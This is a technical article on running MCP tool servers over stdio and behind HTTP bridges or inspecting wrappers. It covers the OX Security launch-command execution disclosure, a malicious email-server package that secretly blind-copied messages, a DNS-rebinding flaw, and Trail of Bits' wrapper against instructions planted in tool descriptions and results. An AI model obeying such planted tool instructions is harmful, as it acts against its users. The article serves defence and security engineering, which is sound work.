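People still run tool servers over stdio mainly because a local server can access the user's machine. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes local servers as running under the user's identity, with the user's file system and environment. The file server from the earlier examples can therefore edit `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` in place. A remote version would need its own copy of the project, or a helper program on the laptop to fetch files for it. The same applies to a server that controls the user's browser or runs a project's tests.

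A stdio server doesn't open a port, so its developer never has to choose a port number, two applications can each start a copy without a port conflict, and other machines can't connect to it.

A stdio server doesn't need a login step either. MCP's authorization framework doesn't cover stdio, and Zuplo, a company that sells API gateways, tells developers in its MCP glossary that stdio servers shouldn't follow it. The client normally holds the other end of both pipes, so the server has nobody else to authenticate. The developer therefore doesn't have to implement OAuth, but calls carry no token that a gateway could use to identify the caller.

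Finally, the client starts and stops the server, so the user has no background service to install or look after. Because the July 2026 revision removed sessions, the client can also resend any request that a crash interrupted, though a resent call might repeat a change that the crashed process had already made. The developer has no hosting bill, because the server runs on the user's computer.

### What the specification recommends

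In 2025 the specification explicitly favoured stdio. The June and November revisions both contain the sentence "Clients SHOULD support stdio whenever possible" (Model Context Protocol, *Transports*, 2025). In internet standards, a capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside only for a good reason.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol drops the sentence. It is on neither the general transports page nor the stdio page, and the list of changes published with the revision doesn't include the removal. The sentence may simply have been lost when someone rewrote the page.

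MCP's maintainers aren't abandoning stdio. It is still the first of the protocol's two standard transports, and the July revision deprecates a different one, HTTP+SSE, the predecessor of Streamable HTTP. Under a policy adopted in the same revision, a feature must be deprecated for at least twelve months before it is removed. If the maintainers follow that policy, stdio will be part of MCP until at least the end of 2027.

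### How common are stdio servers?

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (July 2026), Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi studied 1,723 applications that connect to tool servers, but they didn't count transports and instead cite an earlier study on them. They found the applications by searching GitHub for repositories with at least ten stars and using a language model to pick out the relevant ones. They recorded how each application stores its list of servers and what control it gives the user over tool calls.

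*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 341 clients from four online directories. As of August 2025, 339 of them supported stdio and only 95 supported Streamable HTTP. But the paper's introduction gives stdio 38.1% of clients and SSE 56.9%. Those shares and a small remainder add up to 100%, so they may count each client only under its main transport, whereas the other count includes every transport a client supports. The 339 figure is the more plausible measure of support, given what the specification recommended at the time. However, it is more than a year old, and a client that can start stdio servers may not be running any.

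The best source on published servers is the official MCP registry, a public catalogue where developers list their servers. Afsar (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026) downloaded the whole catalogue in July 2026 and again in August. Kraishan (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026) also downloaded it all in August, but counted every published version of each server. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, 2026) looked for remote servers to test in October.

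| Count | Entries | Offer a package to install | Offer a remote address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afsar, 14 July 2026 | 16,548 servers | 55.5% | 47.8% |
| Afsar, 22 August 2026 | 24,135 servers | 48.7% | 54.8% |
| Kraishan, August 2026 | 72,606 versions | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 24 October 2026 | 49,562 latest versions | Not counted | 63.2% |

Some servers offer both, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%. Kraishan's figures look very different because a server with twenty releases counts twenty times, and installable packages seem to have more releases than hosted servers. Wang and colleagues accepted only active entries with a fixed HTTPS address for Streamable HTTP, which is a stricter test than Afsar's, so looser counting doesn't explain the rise in remote servers between August and October.

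A package to install could also run as a local web service instead of over stdio. Afsar separately counted the npm packages that declare stdio as their transport. These grew from 5,804 to 7,414 in under six weeks, while their share of the registry fell from 35.1% to 30.7%. The count excludes servers written in Python or distributed as container images, so the total number of stdio servers is higher. It is fairly clear that developers are publishing more stdio servers than before and that remote servers are growing faster, though two snapshots can't establish a long trend.

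Many published stdio servers probably aren't in use. Afsar drew 400 npm packages at random, launched each one once without credentials, and tried to complete the MCP handshake. Only 195 succeeded. Another 53 needed credentials, two were unavailable, and 150 failed for other reasons. Some of these 150 might have worked on a second attempt, but most probably had no regular users.

Internet scans can't find stdio servers, because these servers have no address to scan. Padilla confirmed 640 public tool servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them, all over HTTP, and the servers that Zhou and colleagues found are also all remote. Registries list only what developers have published, so they miss a company's private servers and can't show how many people have installed a package or how many tool calls it receives.

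An organisation that wants its own figure has to search its own machines for launch commands. This is awkward because applications store their server lists in different ways. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of applications keep the list in a file, but the most common file name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of those. Nearly a quarter of all applications used a database, either instead of a file or alongside one. An inventory tool that looks only for `mcp.json` would miss most of the entries.

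### The OX Security disclosure

In April 2026 the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which argues that MCP has a critical vulnerability at its core. The dispute is over how the official software kits start a stdio server. A kit takes the command, arguments and environment it has been given, usually from a configuration entry, and has the operating system run the command with them. OX Security calls this "direct configuration-to-command execution" and reports that all of Anthropic's kits do it, whatever the programming language.

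The kit doesn't check that the command starts a tool server. Checking would be hard, because a program identifies itself as a tool server by answering an MCP message, and it must be running to do that. If the program is something else, the connection fails, but the program has still run with the permissions of the application that launched it.

On a laptop where the user wrote the entry, this is no different from typing the command into a terminal. It becomes dangerous when an untrusted person can write or change the entry. OX Security first found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let developers configure a custom stdio server, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*. If a web application offers such a feature without restricting it, a visitor who can fill in the entry can run programs on the operator's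 machine. The researchers told ITPro that they had executed commands on six live services of companies with paying customers. They also reported more than 30 disclosures to affected projects and ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), all rated high or critical.

OX Security's estimates of the exposure are much larger. It gives three numbers:

- **More than 150 million downloads.** This adds up downloads of the affected packages. Automated build systems download the same package again and again, so it isn't a number of machines or users.
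- **More than 7,000 publicly accessible servers.** This is the closest of the three to a direct observation. Since a stdio server can't be reached from the internet, these are presumably web-facing applications that can launch one.
- **Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.** This is an upper estimate for the whole ecosystem, nearly thirty times the number of accessible servers.

The attack depends on an untrusted person controlling the launch command, and none of these numbers shows how many installations allow that. The six live services and the ten CVEs are better evidence that the problem is real, but they don't show how widespread it is.

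Anthropic replied that the behaviour is expected. *Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE*, an account by the security vendor PolicyLayer, reports that Anthropic called the stdio execution model a secure default and made developers responsible for sanitising what they pass to it. The kits did not change, and individual projects fixed their own code.

There's a good argument for this position. The stdio transport works by launching a command, so a kit that refused to launch commands couldn't support it. A list of permitted commands would offer limited protection, because programs such as `node` and `npx` exist to run other code. Smimite, whose team makes the compliance tool CISO Assistant, read the advisory to audit the team's own tool server and concluded that the finding was narrower than the headline suggested. On this reading, the flaw lies in applications that accept launch parameters from untrusted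 people.

OX Security argues that this is an architectural decision and that Anthropic is the one who can change it. In its technical write-up, it complains of "No Input Sanitization, No Warning". Figures from Majeed and colleagues give the argument some support. They found that 81.1% of the applications they studied use an official kit, so a safer default there would reach most developers at once. The developers of the other 18.9% wrote their own client code and would have to make the change themselves.

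Smimite's description of the flaw seems more accurate. But if developers of dozens of separate projects passed untrusted input to the same function, many of them evidently didn't realise that text entered in a settings form would run as a command. That's a strong reason to put a prominent warning in the kits, and perhaps to make developers opt in before an application accepts launch commands at run time, but a weaker reason to call the whole transport broken.

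### Why message inspection comes too late

The harm in these cases happens at launch. In the system-call trace for the file server, the child process calls `execve` before the client writes its first line to the pipe. A malicious command can already read files or open a connection at that point. Even a gateway that received every MCP message would have nothing to inspect yet, and if the program never responds as a tool server, no tool call will follow.

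Approval prompts in the application usually have the same weakness. Majeed and colleagues looked for prompts that ask the user before a tool call, when the server is already running, and found them in only 37.2% of the applications they classified. More applications, 77.2%, let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance. That setting can prevent a launch only if the application checks it before starting the server.

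PolicyLayer recommends blocking public access to any system that launches stdio servers and monitoring the command lines of the processes it starts. Neither measure involves reading MCP messages. The first is an ordinary firewall rule that works well for a web application but doesn't protect a laptop user who pastes in a bad entry.

### A malicious server package

A launch command can be exactly what the user intended and still start a harmful program. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that posed as the tool server of the email delivery service Postmark. Its early versions sent email as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that blind-copied every message to the attacker. The package is no longer on npm, but its removal from the registry doesn't delete it from computers that have already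 installed it.

The harm here occurred during ordinary tool calls, but inspecting those calls wouldn't have revealed it. The client sent the recipient, subject and text that the model had chosen, and the server added the hidden address afterwards, so a local gateway reading the pipe would have seen a normal request to send an email. A proxy that decrypted the server's traffic to Postmark would have been more likely to detect the extra recipient, because the outgoing request included it.

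The change to `postmark-mcp` would also have been hard to catch by watching for unusual updates. According to Kraishan, 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official registry had changed their advertised description, packages or remote addresses at some point, so such updates are routine. The registry doesn't record tool definitions. `postmark-mcp` kept the same name and stated function, and only someone who compared the code of the two versions would have noticed the change.

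### A gateway for network services

The problem is different when the tools are already on a network, as they are at Uber. On 1 October 2026 the company described a central gateway that hosts more than 800 MCP servers and over 5,000 tools for its internal agents. Most of what the gateway offers comes from services Uber already ran. The company had thousands of these, with their own interfaces, and its engineers didn't want each team to write a tool server by hand.

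They built a program called AutoCrawler instead. It regularly scans the company's catalogue of interface definitions and generates a tool for each operation it finds. New tools start out disabled. AutoCrawler can also register servers that teams have written specifically for MCP. When an agent calls a tool, the gateway translates the MCP message into a request in the service's protocol, which may be HTTP, gRPC or TChannel (the last two let programs call functions on other machines), and converts the reply back into an MCP result.

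For many of these tools, the "server" is an entry in the gateway's registry, with no separate process to launch. The gateway itself makes the request to the service behind the entry. An agent that uses such an entry has to go through the gateway, so Uber can apply its rules in one place. InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026) lists access controls, redaction of sensitive data and filtering of responses among the gateway's features.

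A company could move its sales database server to this model without much trouble, because the database can accept connections over the network. The file server is harder to move, since the files it edits are on Ana's laptop. If an Uber engineer added a stdio server to an application on a laptop, the central gateway wouldn't receive the calls to that server.

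## Can a stdio server be put behind an HTTP endpoint?

Yes, a bridge can start the stdio server as its own child process and accept HTTP requests for it. The server's code stays the same, and the client connects to a URL instead of running a command. Whether a network gateway then receives the calls depends on where the bridge runs.

### How a bridge works

*Supergateway* documents an open-source bridge of that name. This command would put the file server at `http://localhost:8000/mcp`:

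```sh
npx -y supergateway --stdio "node files-server.js /home/ana/project" \
  --outputTransport streamableHttp --port 8000
```

Two other bridges are both called `mcp-proxy`. Claude Code Marketplaces' *MCP Proxy Server* describes one written in TypeScript, and *MCP Proxy* describes one written in Python. The details differ, but a minimal bridge for a single client works like this:

```text
at startup:
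    launch the server command with pipes on its standard streams
    listen on a port

when a POST arrives:
    check the headers against the body
    waiting[id] = this HTTP response, left open
    write the body to the child as one line

when the child writes a line:
    a reply         -> send it to waiting[id] and finish that response
    a notification  -> send it on the stream of the request it belongs to

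when the client closes a response stream early:
    write notifications/cancelled with that id to the child
```

A request body may span several lines, so the bridge has to remove the line breaks before it writes the body to the child. This is safe because JSON represents a line break inside a string as the two characters `\n`.

The bridge matches each reply to its request by `id`, since the child may answer a quick call before a slow one. If the reply is the first thing the child writes for a request, the bridge can return it as a single JSON object. If the child reports progress first, the bridge needs an event stream, which is an HTTP response that delivers several messages and ends with the reply. Model Context Protocol recommends adding the header `X-Accel-Buffering: no` to these streams, because a proxy such as nginx might otherwise hold the messages and deliver them late.

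The bridge must also translate cancellation. An HTTP client cancels a call by closing its response stream, but the child's pipe stays open, so the bridge has to send the child an explicit cancellation message. Otherwise, the file server could keep changing files after the user cancels.

The bridge checks the headers and then drops them, because the pipe has no place for them. Moving a server behind a bridge can also make a tool that worked over stdio disappear. Developers can mark arguments to be copied into headers. A stdio client may ignore these marks, but an HTTP client must leave out any tool with an invalid one, such as a mark on a list of paths.

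A bridge can also mediate calls, since they all pass through it. If Ana adds `--tools read_file` to the Supergateway command, the bridge removes all other tools from the list and returns an "Unknown tool" error for calls to them, without forwarding those calls to the server.

### Two clients that use the same request id

A client that launches its own stdio server has the pipe to itself, so its request ids only have to differ from each other. A bridge may have several clients, and many clients number their requests from 0 or 1. Suppose Ana and Ben both use a bridge in front of the sales database, and it passes their requests to one shared child:

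```text
Ana    -> bridge   id 1   SELECT count(*) FROM orders
Ben    -> bridge   id 1   SELECT max(salary) FROM staff
bridge -> child    both lines, unchanged
child  -> bridge   id 1   1842
child  -> bridge   id 1   96000
```

In the minimal bridge above, Ben's request overwrites Ana's entry in `waiting`. Ben receives 1842 as the highest salary, the second reply has no entry left to match, and Ana's request eventually times out. Keeping both entries and answering them in order of arrival wouldn't be safe either, because Ana would receive the salary if Ben's query finished first.

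One remedy is for the bridge to rewrite the ids. It sends Ana's request to the child as 101 and Ben's as 102, records which is which, and restores the original 1 in each reply. It has to make the same substitution in cancellations and treat progress tokens, which link progress messages to a call, similarly. The TypeScript `mcp-proxy` uses one connection to the child for all its clients and, according to Claude Code Marketplaces, restores the caller's own token on progress messages.

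The other remedy is to start one child process per session. Before July 2026, an HTTP server could issue a session id during the handshake, and the client repeated it in every later request. A bridge can use this id to choose the child process. PyPI's *mcp-stdio* describes a bridge that does this for older clients, so that identical request ids from different clients are never sent through the same pipe. Supergateway starts a separate server process for each connection when it serves the older HTTP+SSE transport or WebSockets.

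A child process shared between clients uses less memory, but the clients also share any state the server keeps between calls, such as an open database transaction. The server can't identify the user behind each call, because the bridge appears as its only client. When a server built for the older protocol needs to ask the user a question, it writes a request to standard output that isn't linked to a particular call, so the bridge would have no reliable way to choose which user should receive it. The TypeScript `mcp-proxy` doesn't relay these requests.

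Giving each client its own child process avoids most of this, but the number of processes grows with the number of clients, and processes can be left running when clients disconnect without ending their sessions. By default, `mcp-stdio` refuses new sessions once 100 are open. It can also shut down idle sessions if the operator turns that on. With its OAuth support enabled, it ties each session to the user who opened it and rejects the session id if it arrives with another user's token.

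For a database that several people query, separate child processes are safer. Rewriting ids is enough if the server keeps no state between calls and uses the same credentials for everyone.

### What the stateless protocol changes

The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a bridge for new clients can't use a session id to choose a child process. Two clients can still both send a request with id 1, so a bridge that shares one child process between them must still rewrite the ids.

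A bridge could instead start a new child for every request. When Supergateway combines several servers at one URL under the new protocol, each tool call starts only the server it is for. This keeps callers separate, but every call must wait for a program to start, which can be slow for a server launched through `npx`. A third option, if the bridge authenticates its callers, is to keep one child for each user.

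A server can keep state even when the protocol is stateless. Model Context Protocol tells developers to have a tool return an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. If the sales server opened a transaction and returned the handle `tx-7`, the next call would work only if it reached the same process or the server had stored the transaction outside its own memory. A bridge that starts a new child process for every call would break a server that keeps transactions only in memory, even though each message was valid.

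Calls that need an answer from the user raise a similar problem. Under the new protocol, the server ends the first response with the result type `input_required`, and the client repeats the call under a new id with the answers attached. Supergateway keeps the state needed to continue these calls for up to five minutes of inactivity and stores it for at most 64 calls, so a user who takes longer than five minutes to confirm a deletion may have to start again.

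#### Translating between old and new versions

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls versions that begin with a handshake "legacy" and those from July 2026 onward "modern". A client and a server that have no version in common can't work together. A bridge between them can fix this, but only if it does more than copy lines:

| Client | Server behind the bridge | What the bridge has to do |
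|---|---|---|
| Legacy | Legacy | Relay the handshake, or repeat it for each new child |
| Modern | Modern | Forward each request with its metadata |
| Modern | Legacy | Perform the handshake itself, answer `server/discover`, and add the fields that modern results require |
| Legacy | Modern | Answer the handshake itself, remember the client's version and capabilities, and add suitable metadata to each request |

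Questions for the user are the hardest part of the modern-to-legacy case. Suppose a legacy file server needs confirmation before it deletes `notes.txt`. It sends a request to the bridge and waits with the tool call unfinished. The bridge has to return an `input_required` result to the client and keep the server's request open. When the client repeats the call with the user's answer, the bridge must pass only the answer to the server. If it also forwarded the repeated call, the server would begin a second deletion.

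Bridges differ in how much of this they do. The TypeScript `mcp-proxy` negotiates separately with its clients and its child process, so legacy and modern clients can both make ordinary tool calls to either kind of server. It distinguishes the two kinds of client by the metadata in each request. By default it uses the legacy handshake with the child process, so the operator has to add `--upstreamProtocol auto` for a server that supports only the modern protocol.

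Supergateway works only if the client and the stdio server share a protocol version. If the server is legacy and the client supports both the modern and legacy protocols, the client can fall back to the legacy handshake. agentgateway's *MCP spec compatibility* describes a similar fallback for that open-source gateway and tells operators to make sure their clients can handle the older flow. A client that supports only the modern protocol would presumably fail with a legacy server behind either gateway. Operators will probably encounter this combination for some time, because the official TypeScript kit still uses the 2025 protocol by default.

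Gateways also affect caching. For example, agentgateway marks the responses it relays as not cacheable because its rules may give two users different tool lists, so a client may have to request the list more often than if it connected to the server directly.

### Where the bridge runs

For a network gateway, the location of the bridge matters more than the program chosen:

| | On the user's machine | On the gateway's host | In a hosted sandbox |
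|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Supergateway or `mcp-proxy` on Ana's laptop | agentgateway launches the command | TrueFoundry launches the command |
| Files the server can reach | Ana's | Those on the gateway's host | Those in the sandbox |
| Credentials it holds | Ana's | Those the operator configures, often shared | Shared or per user |
| Do calls cross the network gateway? | Not at a loopback address | Yes | Yes |

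#### On the user's machine

With the bridge on her laptop, Ana can replace the file server's launch command with a URL:

```json
"files": {
  "type": "http",
  "url": "http://127.0.0.1:8000/mcp"
}
```

Her calls to the bridge are now HTTP requests, but they go to a loopback address, so they never leave the laptop. A local gateway could inspect them, but the company's network gateway still doesn't receive them.

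To bring these calls to the network gateway, an administrator would have to put the gateway's URL in the client's entry and make the bridge accept connections from other machines, so that the gateway could forward each call back to the laptop. With the Python `mcp-proxy`, the command would be roughly:

```sh
mcp-proxy --host=0.0.0.0 --port=8000 \
  --allowed-host ana-laptop.example.com:8000 \
  -- node files-server.js /home/ana/project
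```

The address 0.0.0.0 means every network interface. The gateway also needs a way to reach the laptop, which may be behind a home router or change its address when Ana travels. A call to read a file on her own disk would then go from the laptop to the gateway and back. Ana could still avoid the gateway by using the loopback address or restoring the old launch command.

A tunnel solves the addressing problem by giving the bridge a public URL. Supergateway's instructions show this with ngrok, a tunnelling service, and a server that exposes the current folder. The example doesn't set an access key, and *Supergateway* warns that by default "anyone who can reach the port can use the server". Anyone who copied these commands would put a folder on the internet, protected only by a URL that others are unlikely to know.

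#### On the gateway's host

Suez (2026), in *Agentgateway out the gate with support for the 2026-07-28 MCP specification*, describes an MCP gateway as a server to the agents and a client to the servers behind it. If the gateway can also launch commands, it doesn't need a separate bridge. agentgateway's *stdio Transport* gives a configuration of this kind. For the file server, the relevant part would be:

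```yaml
targets:
- name: files
  stdio:
    cmd: node
    args: ["files-server.js", "/srv/project"]
```

Clients connect to the gateway's URL. Before passing a call to the child process, the gateway can authenticate the client, apply rules to individual tools and log the call. It can do this only for calls that use this entry. But `/srv/project` is a folder on the gateway's host, so the server can't open Ana's `notes.txt` unless someone copies or mounts her project there.

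The sales database server suits this arrangement much better, because it only needs a password and a network connection to the database. The company can keep that password on the gateway's host instead of putting it on every laptop. But the database then receives everyone's queries under the same account. If the company also moved GitHub's local server behind the gateway and gave it one token, every issue created through it would appear to come from the token's owner, and the company could link an issue to the person who asked for it only by checking the gateway's log.

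According to agentgateway, several clients share a server in this setup, but a configuration guide on Mintlify describes a new process for each client connection. The clients may share the configuration entry but not the process. An operator should test whether clients share a process before running a server that keeps private data in memory.

Launching commands on the gateway also runs third-party code alongside the program that enforces the rules. A malicious package could try to read the gateway's credentials or change its configuration, which would violate Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification* supports containerised servers, HTTP servers and custom types, and lists isolation between servers as a gateway function.

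Scaling is also a problem. Apache APISIX's *Host MCP Servers via HTTP SSE with APISIX* describes an experimental bridge inside an API gateway that keeps each session on one gateway instance. A company running several instances must therefore configure its load balancer to always send each client to the same instance. The July revision removes this requirement from the protocol, but a server that keeps a transaction in memory still needs this routing.

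#### In a hosted sandbox

A sandbox separates the server from both the laptop and the gateway's host. TrueFoundry's *What is Hosted Stdio-based MCP Server?* describes a service where an administrator can paste in the same `command`, `args` and `env` that a desktop client would use. The gateway runs the command in a sandbox through the `mcp-proxy` library and gives clients an ordinary gateway URL.

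The main limitation is again file access. In TrueFoundry's own example, the file server's tools work only on files inside the sandbox. This setup makes sense for a server that calls an outside API, but it can't replace one meant to edit a local project.

The administrator can supply credentials through an environment variable, using either one value for everyone or a placeholder that the gateway fills with each caller's own credential. With a placeholder, GitHub's server could act for Ana with Ana's token and for Ben with Ben's. The values are part of the sandbox's identity, so a new token leads to a new sandbox, and two users with different tokens presumably get separate processes. They would need separate processes anyway, because the variable is set when the process launches.

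The package download also moves to the sandbox, so a network gateway monitoring Ana's laptop no longer records it. If the download fails, the user doesn't get an error, and the server can stay in the "starting" state indefinitely. TrueFoundry recommends the feature only for local development in code editors, so it probably isn't suitable for a company's production agents.

### Messages and settings that don't cross a bridge

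A bridge usually carries tool calls and their results intact, but often not the messages that a server sends without a request. A legacy stdio server can notify its client over the pipe at any time that its tool list has changed. A modern HTTP client receives such notifications only if it opens a separate stream with `subscriptions/listen`. The TypeScript `mcp-proxy` passes them to that stream, but TrueFoundry's stateless setup doesn't deliver notifications outside the response to a request. The user may then keep working with an outdated tool list until the client requests the list again.

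Log messages can disappear as well. Under the new protocol, a client asks for them in the metadata of each request. The TypeScript `mcp-proxy` can't ask its child for them, so a modern server's logs for individual calls never reach the client. An investigator who relied on those messages would need to collect the server's standard error output or the bridge's own log.

Environment variables are a problem for any bridge with several users. They are fixed when the process starts, so Ana and Ben can't have different values in one shared child process. Even separate child processes get the same values unless the bridge sets them individually. PyPI describes an option that puts the authenticated user's name into each child's environment, but the server must know how to use the name, which can't serve as a password or access token.

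A server started by Ana's editor might also depend on the editor's working directory or on variables from her login session, and these may be different when a bridge starts it. The Python `mcp-proxy` has options to set both, but someone has to notice that they're needed. When the client exits, it no longer stops the server, so the user or an administrator has to manage the bridge as a background service.

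### The new listening port

Unlike a stdio server, a bridge opens a port, and none of these four programs requires a key by default:

| Bridge | Default listening address | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Supergateway | Every interface, port 8000 | Optional key |
| TypeScript `mcp-proxy` | Every interface, port 8080 | Optional key |
| Python `mcp-proxy` | 127.0.0.1, random port | Optional token |
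| `mcp-stdio` | 127.0.0.1, port 8080 | Optional token or OAuth |

The first two defaults go against the specification's advice to listen only on loopback. If a laptop is on a café's wireless network, another customer could call its file server if the laptop's firewall allowed the connection. Supergateway's `--host 127.0.0.1` option prevents this.

Listening on loopback isn't enough to protect the endpoint, because the user's browser runs on the same machine. Docker's MCP Gateway, which runs tool servers and offers them to clients through one connection, had this problem. GCVE's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) reports that versions before 0.28.0 were open to DNS rebinding in both HTTP modes, `sse` and `streaming`.

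An attack could start when the user visited a malicious website or received a malicious advertisement. Once the attacker's domain pointed to the local gateway, the page's script could send tool calls to that gateway and read the results. A network gateway couldn't inspect those calls, because they would go from the browser to a port on the same machine.

Docker's gateway uses stdio with its clients by default. This mode was not affected because, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025), it doesn't listen on any network port. The flaw arose from the HTTP endpoint, and exploiting it didn't require a flaw in the tool servers behind it. GitHub scored the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 9.6, using different versions of the scoring system. When the record was published in December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known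 exploitation.

Checking the `Host` and `Origin` headers stops this attack, because the browser still puts the attacker's domain in both. The Python `mcp-proxy` accepts only trusted host names, and `mcp-stdio` rejects browser requests from origins that the operator hasn't allowed.

Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's responses unless that site allows it through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) headers, so permissive CORS settings weaken this protection without any DNS trick. The TypeScript `mcp-proxy`'s default settings and agentgateway's sample configuration both allow every origin. An operator who runs either on a laptop should restrict the allowed origins to sites that need access, or turn CORS off if no web page needs it.

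An ordinary program on the laptop can get past these checks by leaving out the `Origin` header or sending a false one. Requiring a secret key stops such a program, as long as it can't read the key from a configuration file. A wrapper that keeps stdio on both sides doesn't need to open a port.

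## Can a wrapper in the launch command inspect the calls?

A wrapper can read and refuse the MCP messages that pass between a client and a stdio server. The client launches the wrapper in place of the server, and the wrapper launches the real server. Both connections use stdio, so the wrapper doesn't need a port. The inspection happens on the user's machine, and it covers only the servers whose configuration entries name the wrapper.

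### The changed launch command

Ana's file server starts with this entry:

```json
"files": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["files-server.js", "/home/ana/project"]
}
```

To put mcpsnoop (2026), an open-source debugging tool, in front of it, she names the tool as the command and moves the old command into the arguments:

```json
"files": {
  "command": "mcpsnoop",
  "args": ["--", "node", "files-server.js", "/home/ana/project"]
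}
```

The `--` marks the end of the wrapper's own options, and the rest is the command for the real server. The client's child process is now `mcpsnoop`, and `node` is a child of `mcpsnoop`. Every message crosses two pipes instead of one:

```text
requests   client --> wrapper --> server
replies    client <-- wrapper <-- server
```

Neither the client nor the server needs changes, because each communicates with the wrapper as it would with the other. Environment variables and the working directory normally pass from the client through the wrapper to the server, so a password set in the configuration entry still reaches the server. Moving a server behind an HTTP bridge can easily lose these settings.

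A developer who controls the server's source code can record the messages without a wrapper. *Logging MCP Protocol When Using stdio, Part I* (Ramaswamy, 2025) shows how a Java server can replace its standard streams with versions that also copy everything to a file. The wrapper can record messages for servers whose code the user can't or doesn't want to change.

### Observing with mcpsnoop

mcpsnoop forwards the bytes unchanged in both directions. It also writes a log of each session to disk and sends a copy of every message through a local socket to a viewer, which runs in a second terminal. The viewer matches replies to requests, so it can show how long each call took and which calls are still waiting. The MCP Inspector, the protocol's official debugging tool, can't show this traffic because it connects to the server as a separate client.

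The viewer can also replay a captured call against a fresh copy of the server. This helps find bugs, but the new process still acts on the same external systems, so replaying a call to `issue_write` would open a second issue on GitHub.

The logs can contain anything the client and server exchange, including file contents and passwords, so they need careful handling. mcp.directory's *How to Debug an MCP Server (2026 Guide)* (2026) warns that mcpsnoop's optional redaction works by field name, so a token under an unexpected name or in an error message stays in the log. The guide describes mcpsnoop as a young project with a single maintainer, but it is developing quickly. Version 0.1.0 dates from June 2026, and Terminal Trove's *mcpsnoop* already lists version 0.28.0.

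mcpsnoop has no rules and doesn't refuse calls, so it isn't a mediation point.

### Refusing a call

Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in checkpoint to decide whether an agent may call a particular tool with particular arguments. An enforcing wrapper adds one. In Wazuh's *Agentic / MCP proxy*, the launch command has the same shape as before, plus a file of rules:

```sh
lumen-agent mcp --policy mcp-policy.yaml -- python3 tool_server.py
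```

This wrapper inspects calls and results, and it can remove secrets from a call's arguments before the server receives them. A minimal enforcing wrapper for the file server could work like this:

```text
when the client sends a line:
    msg = parse(line)                 if this fails, log it and drop it
    if msg is a tools/call request:
        if check(msg.params.name, msg.params.arguments) is "deny":
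            send the client an error result with msg.id
            stop here                 the server never receives the call
    if msg is a request:
        waiting[msg.id] = msg.method
    send msg to the server as one line

when the server sends a line:
    msg = parse(line)                 if this fails, log it and drop it
    if msg is a reply:
        method = remove waiting[msg.id]
        if method is "tools/list" and msg has a result:
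            delete forbidden tools from msg.result.tools
    send msg to the client as one line

check(tool, args):
    decision = "allow"
    if tool is forbidden:
        decision = "deny"
    if tool is "read_file" and args.path leads outside /home/ana/project:
        decision = "deny"
    send user, machine, server, tool, args and decision to the policy service
    if the service answers "deny", or doesn't answer within 2 seconds:
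        decision = "deny"
    return decision
```

The wrapper has to store each request because a reply contains an `id` but no method name. Without the `waiting` table, it couldn't distinguish a list of tools from any other result. Glama's *Changelog* for mcpwall, another MCP filter, describes a similar table that lets a rule apply only to the results of one tool. mcpwall deletes each entry after 60 seconds, so such a rule might not apply to the result of a slower call.

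This wrapper sends the server a newly encoded copy of the message it checked, whereas mcpsnoop forwards the original bytes. Re-encoding the message reduces the risk that the server parses it differently from the wrapper.

If the model asks for a file outside the project, the client receives an ordinary result with `isError` set:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
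  "content": [{"type": "text",
    "text": "Blocked by policy: this file is outside the project."}],
  "isError": true}}
```

The model can use this text to tell the user why the call failed instead of retrying it. The wrapper must write its own logs to standard error or a file, never to standard output.

#### What the central service adds

Each wrapped server has its own wrapper process, which receives only that server's messages. A central policy service can combine reports from all the wrappers. For example, it could block an email from one server shortly after another has read a confidential file. It also lets an administrator change a rule once for every laptop.

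The calls still don't cross the network, but the wrapper's reports do. These can include sensitive arguments, so some organisations may prefer to send only the tool's name and the decision. The wrapper can add the user account and the program that launched it, which it can get from the operating system. Both are better evidence than the unverified client name in `_meta`.

The two-second rule in the pseudocode blocks every call when the service is down or the laptop is offline. Allowing calls in that case would keep Ana working but leave only the local rules in force. A reasonable compromise is to allow reads and block anything that changes data.

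### mcp-context-protector

The security company Trail of Bits released a beta of its wrapper, `mcp-context-protector`, in July 2025. Its main purpose is to stop a malicious server from putting instructions for the model into its tool descriptions. The application gives these descriptions to the model at the start, so the instructions can work even if the model never calls the tool, and a check on `tools/call` alone would come too late.

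According to Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), the wrapper blocks a new server until the user has reviewed its instructions, tool descriptions and parameters at the command line, then saves the approved version in a local database. If a tool later changes, the wrapper hides that tool until the user approves it again, and if the server's general instructions change, the wrapper blocks the whole server. A scan at installation would miss changes that arrive with a later update.

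The wrapper can also pass tool results to a separate program that looks for hidden instructions. The wrapper quarantines a suspicious result and sends the client an error instead. If the user decides it was a false alarm, the model can fetch the original through `quarantine_release`, a tool that the wrapper provides.

Trail of Bits names two limitations. The wrapper doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't judge whether a call fits what the user asked for. And if servers change often, users will tire of reviewing the changes and may approve a harmful one. For servers like these, the company suggests central review by security engineers.

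The company still offers the tool. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* gives instructions for installing it from source and pointing it at a server's launch command or, for a remote server, a URL.

### What happened to mcp-scan's proxy

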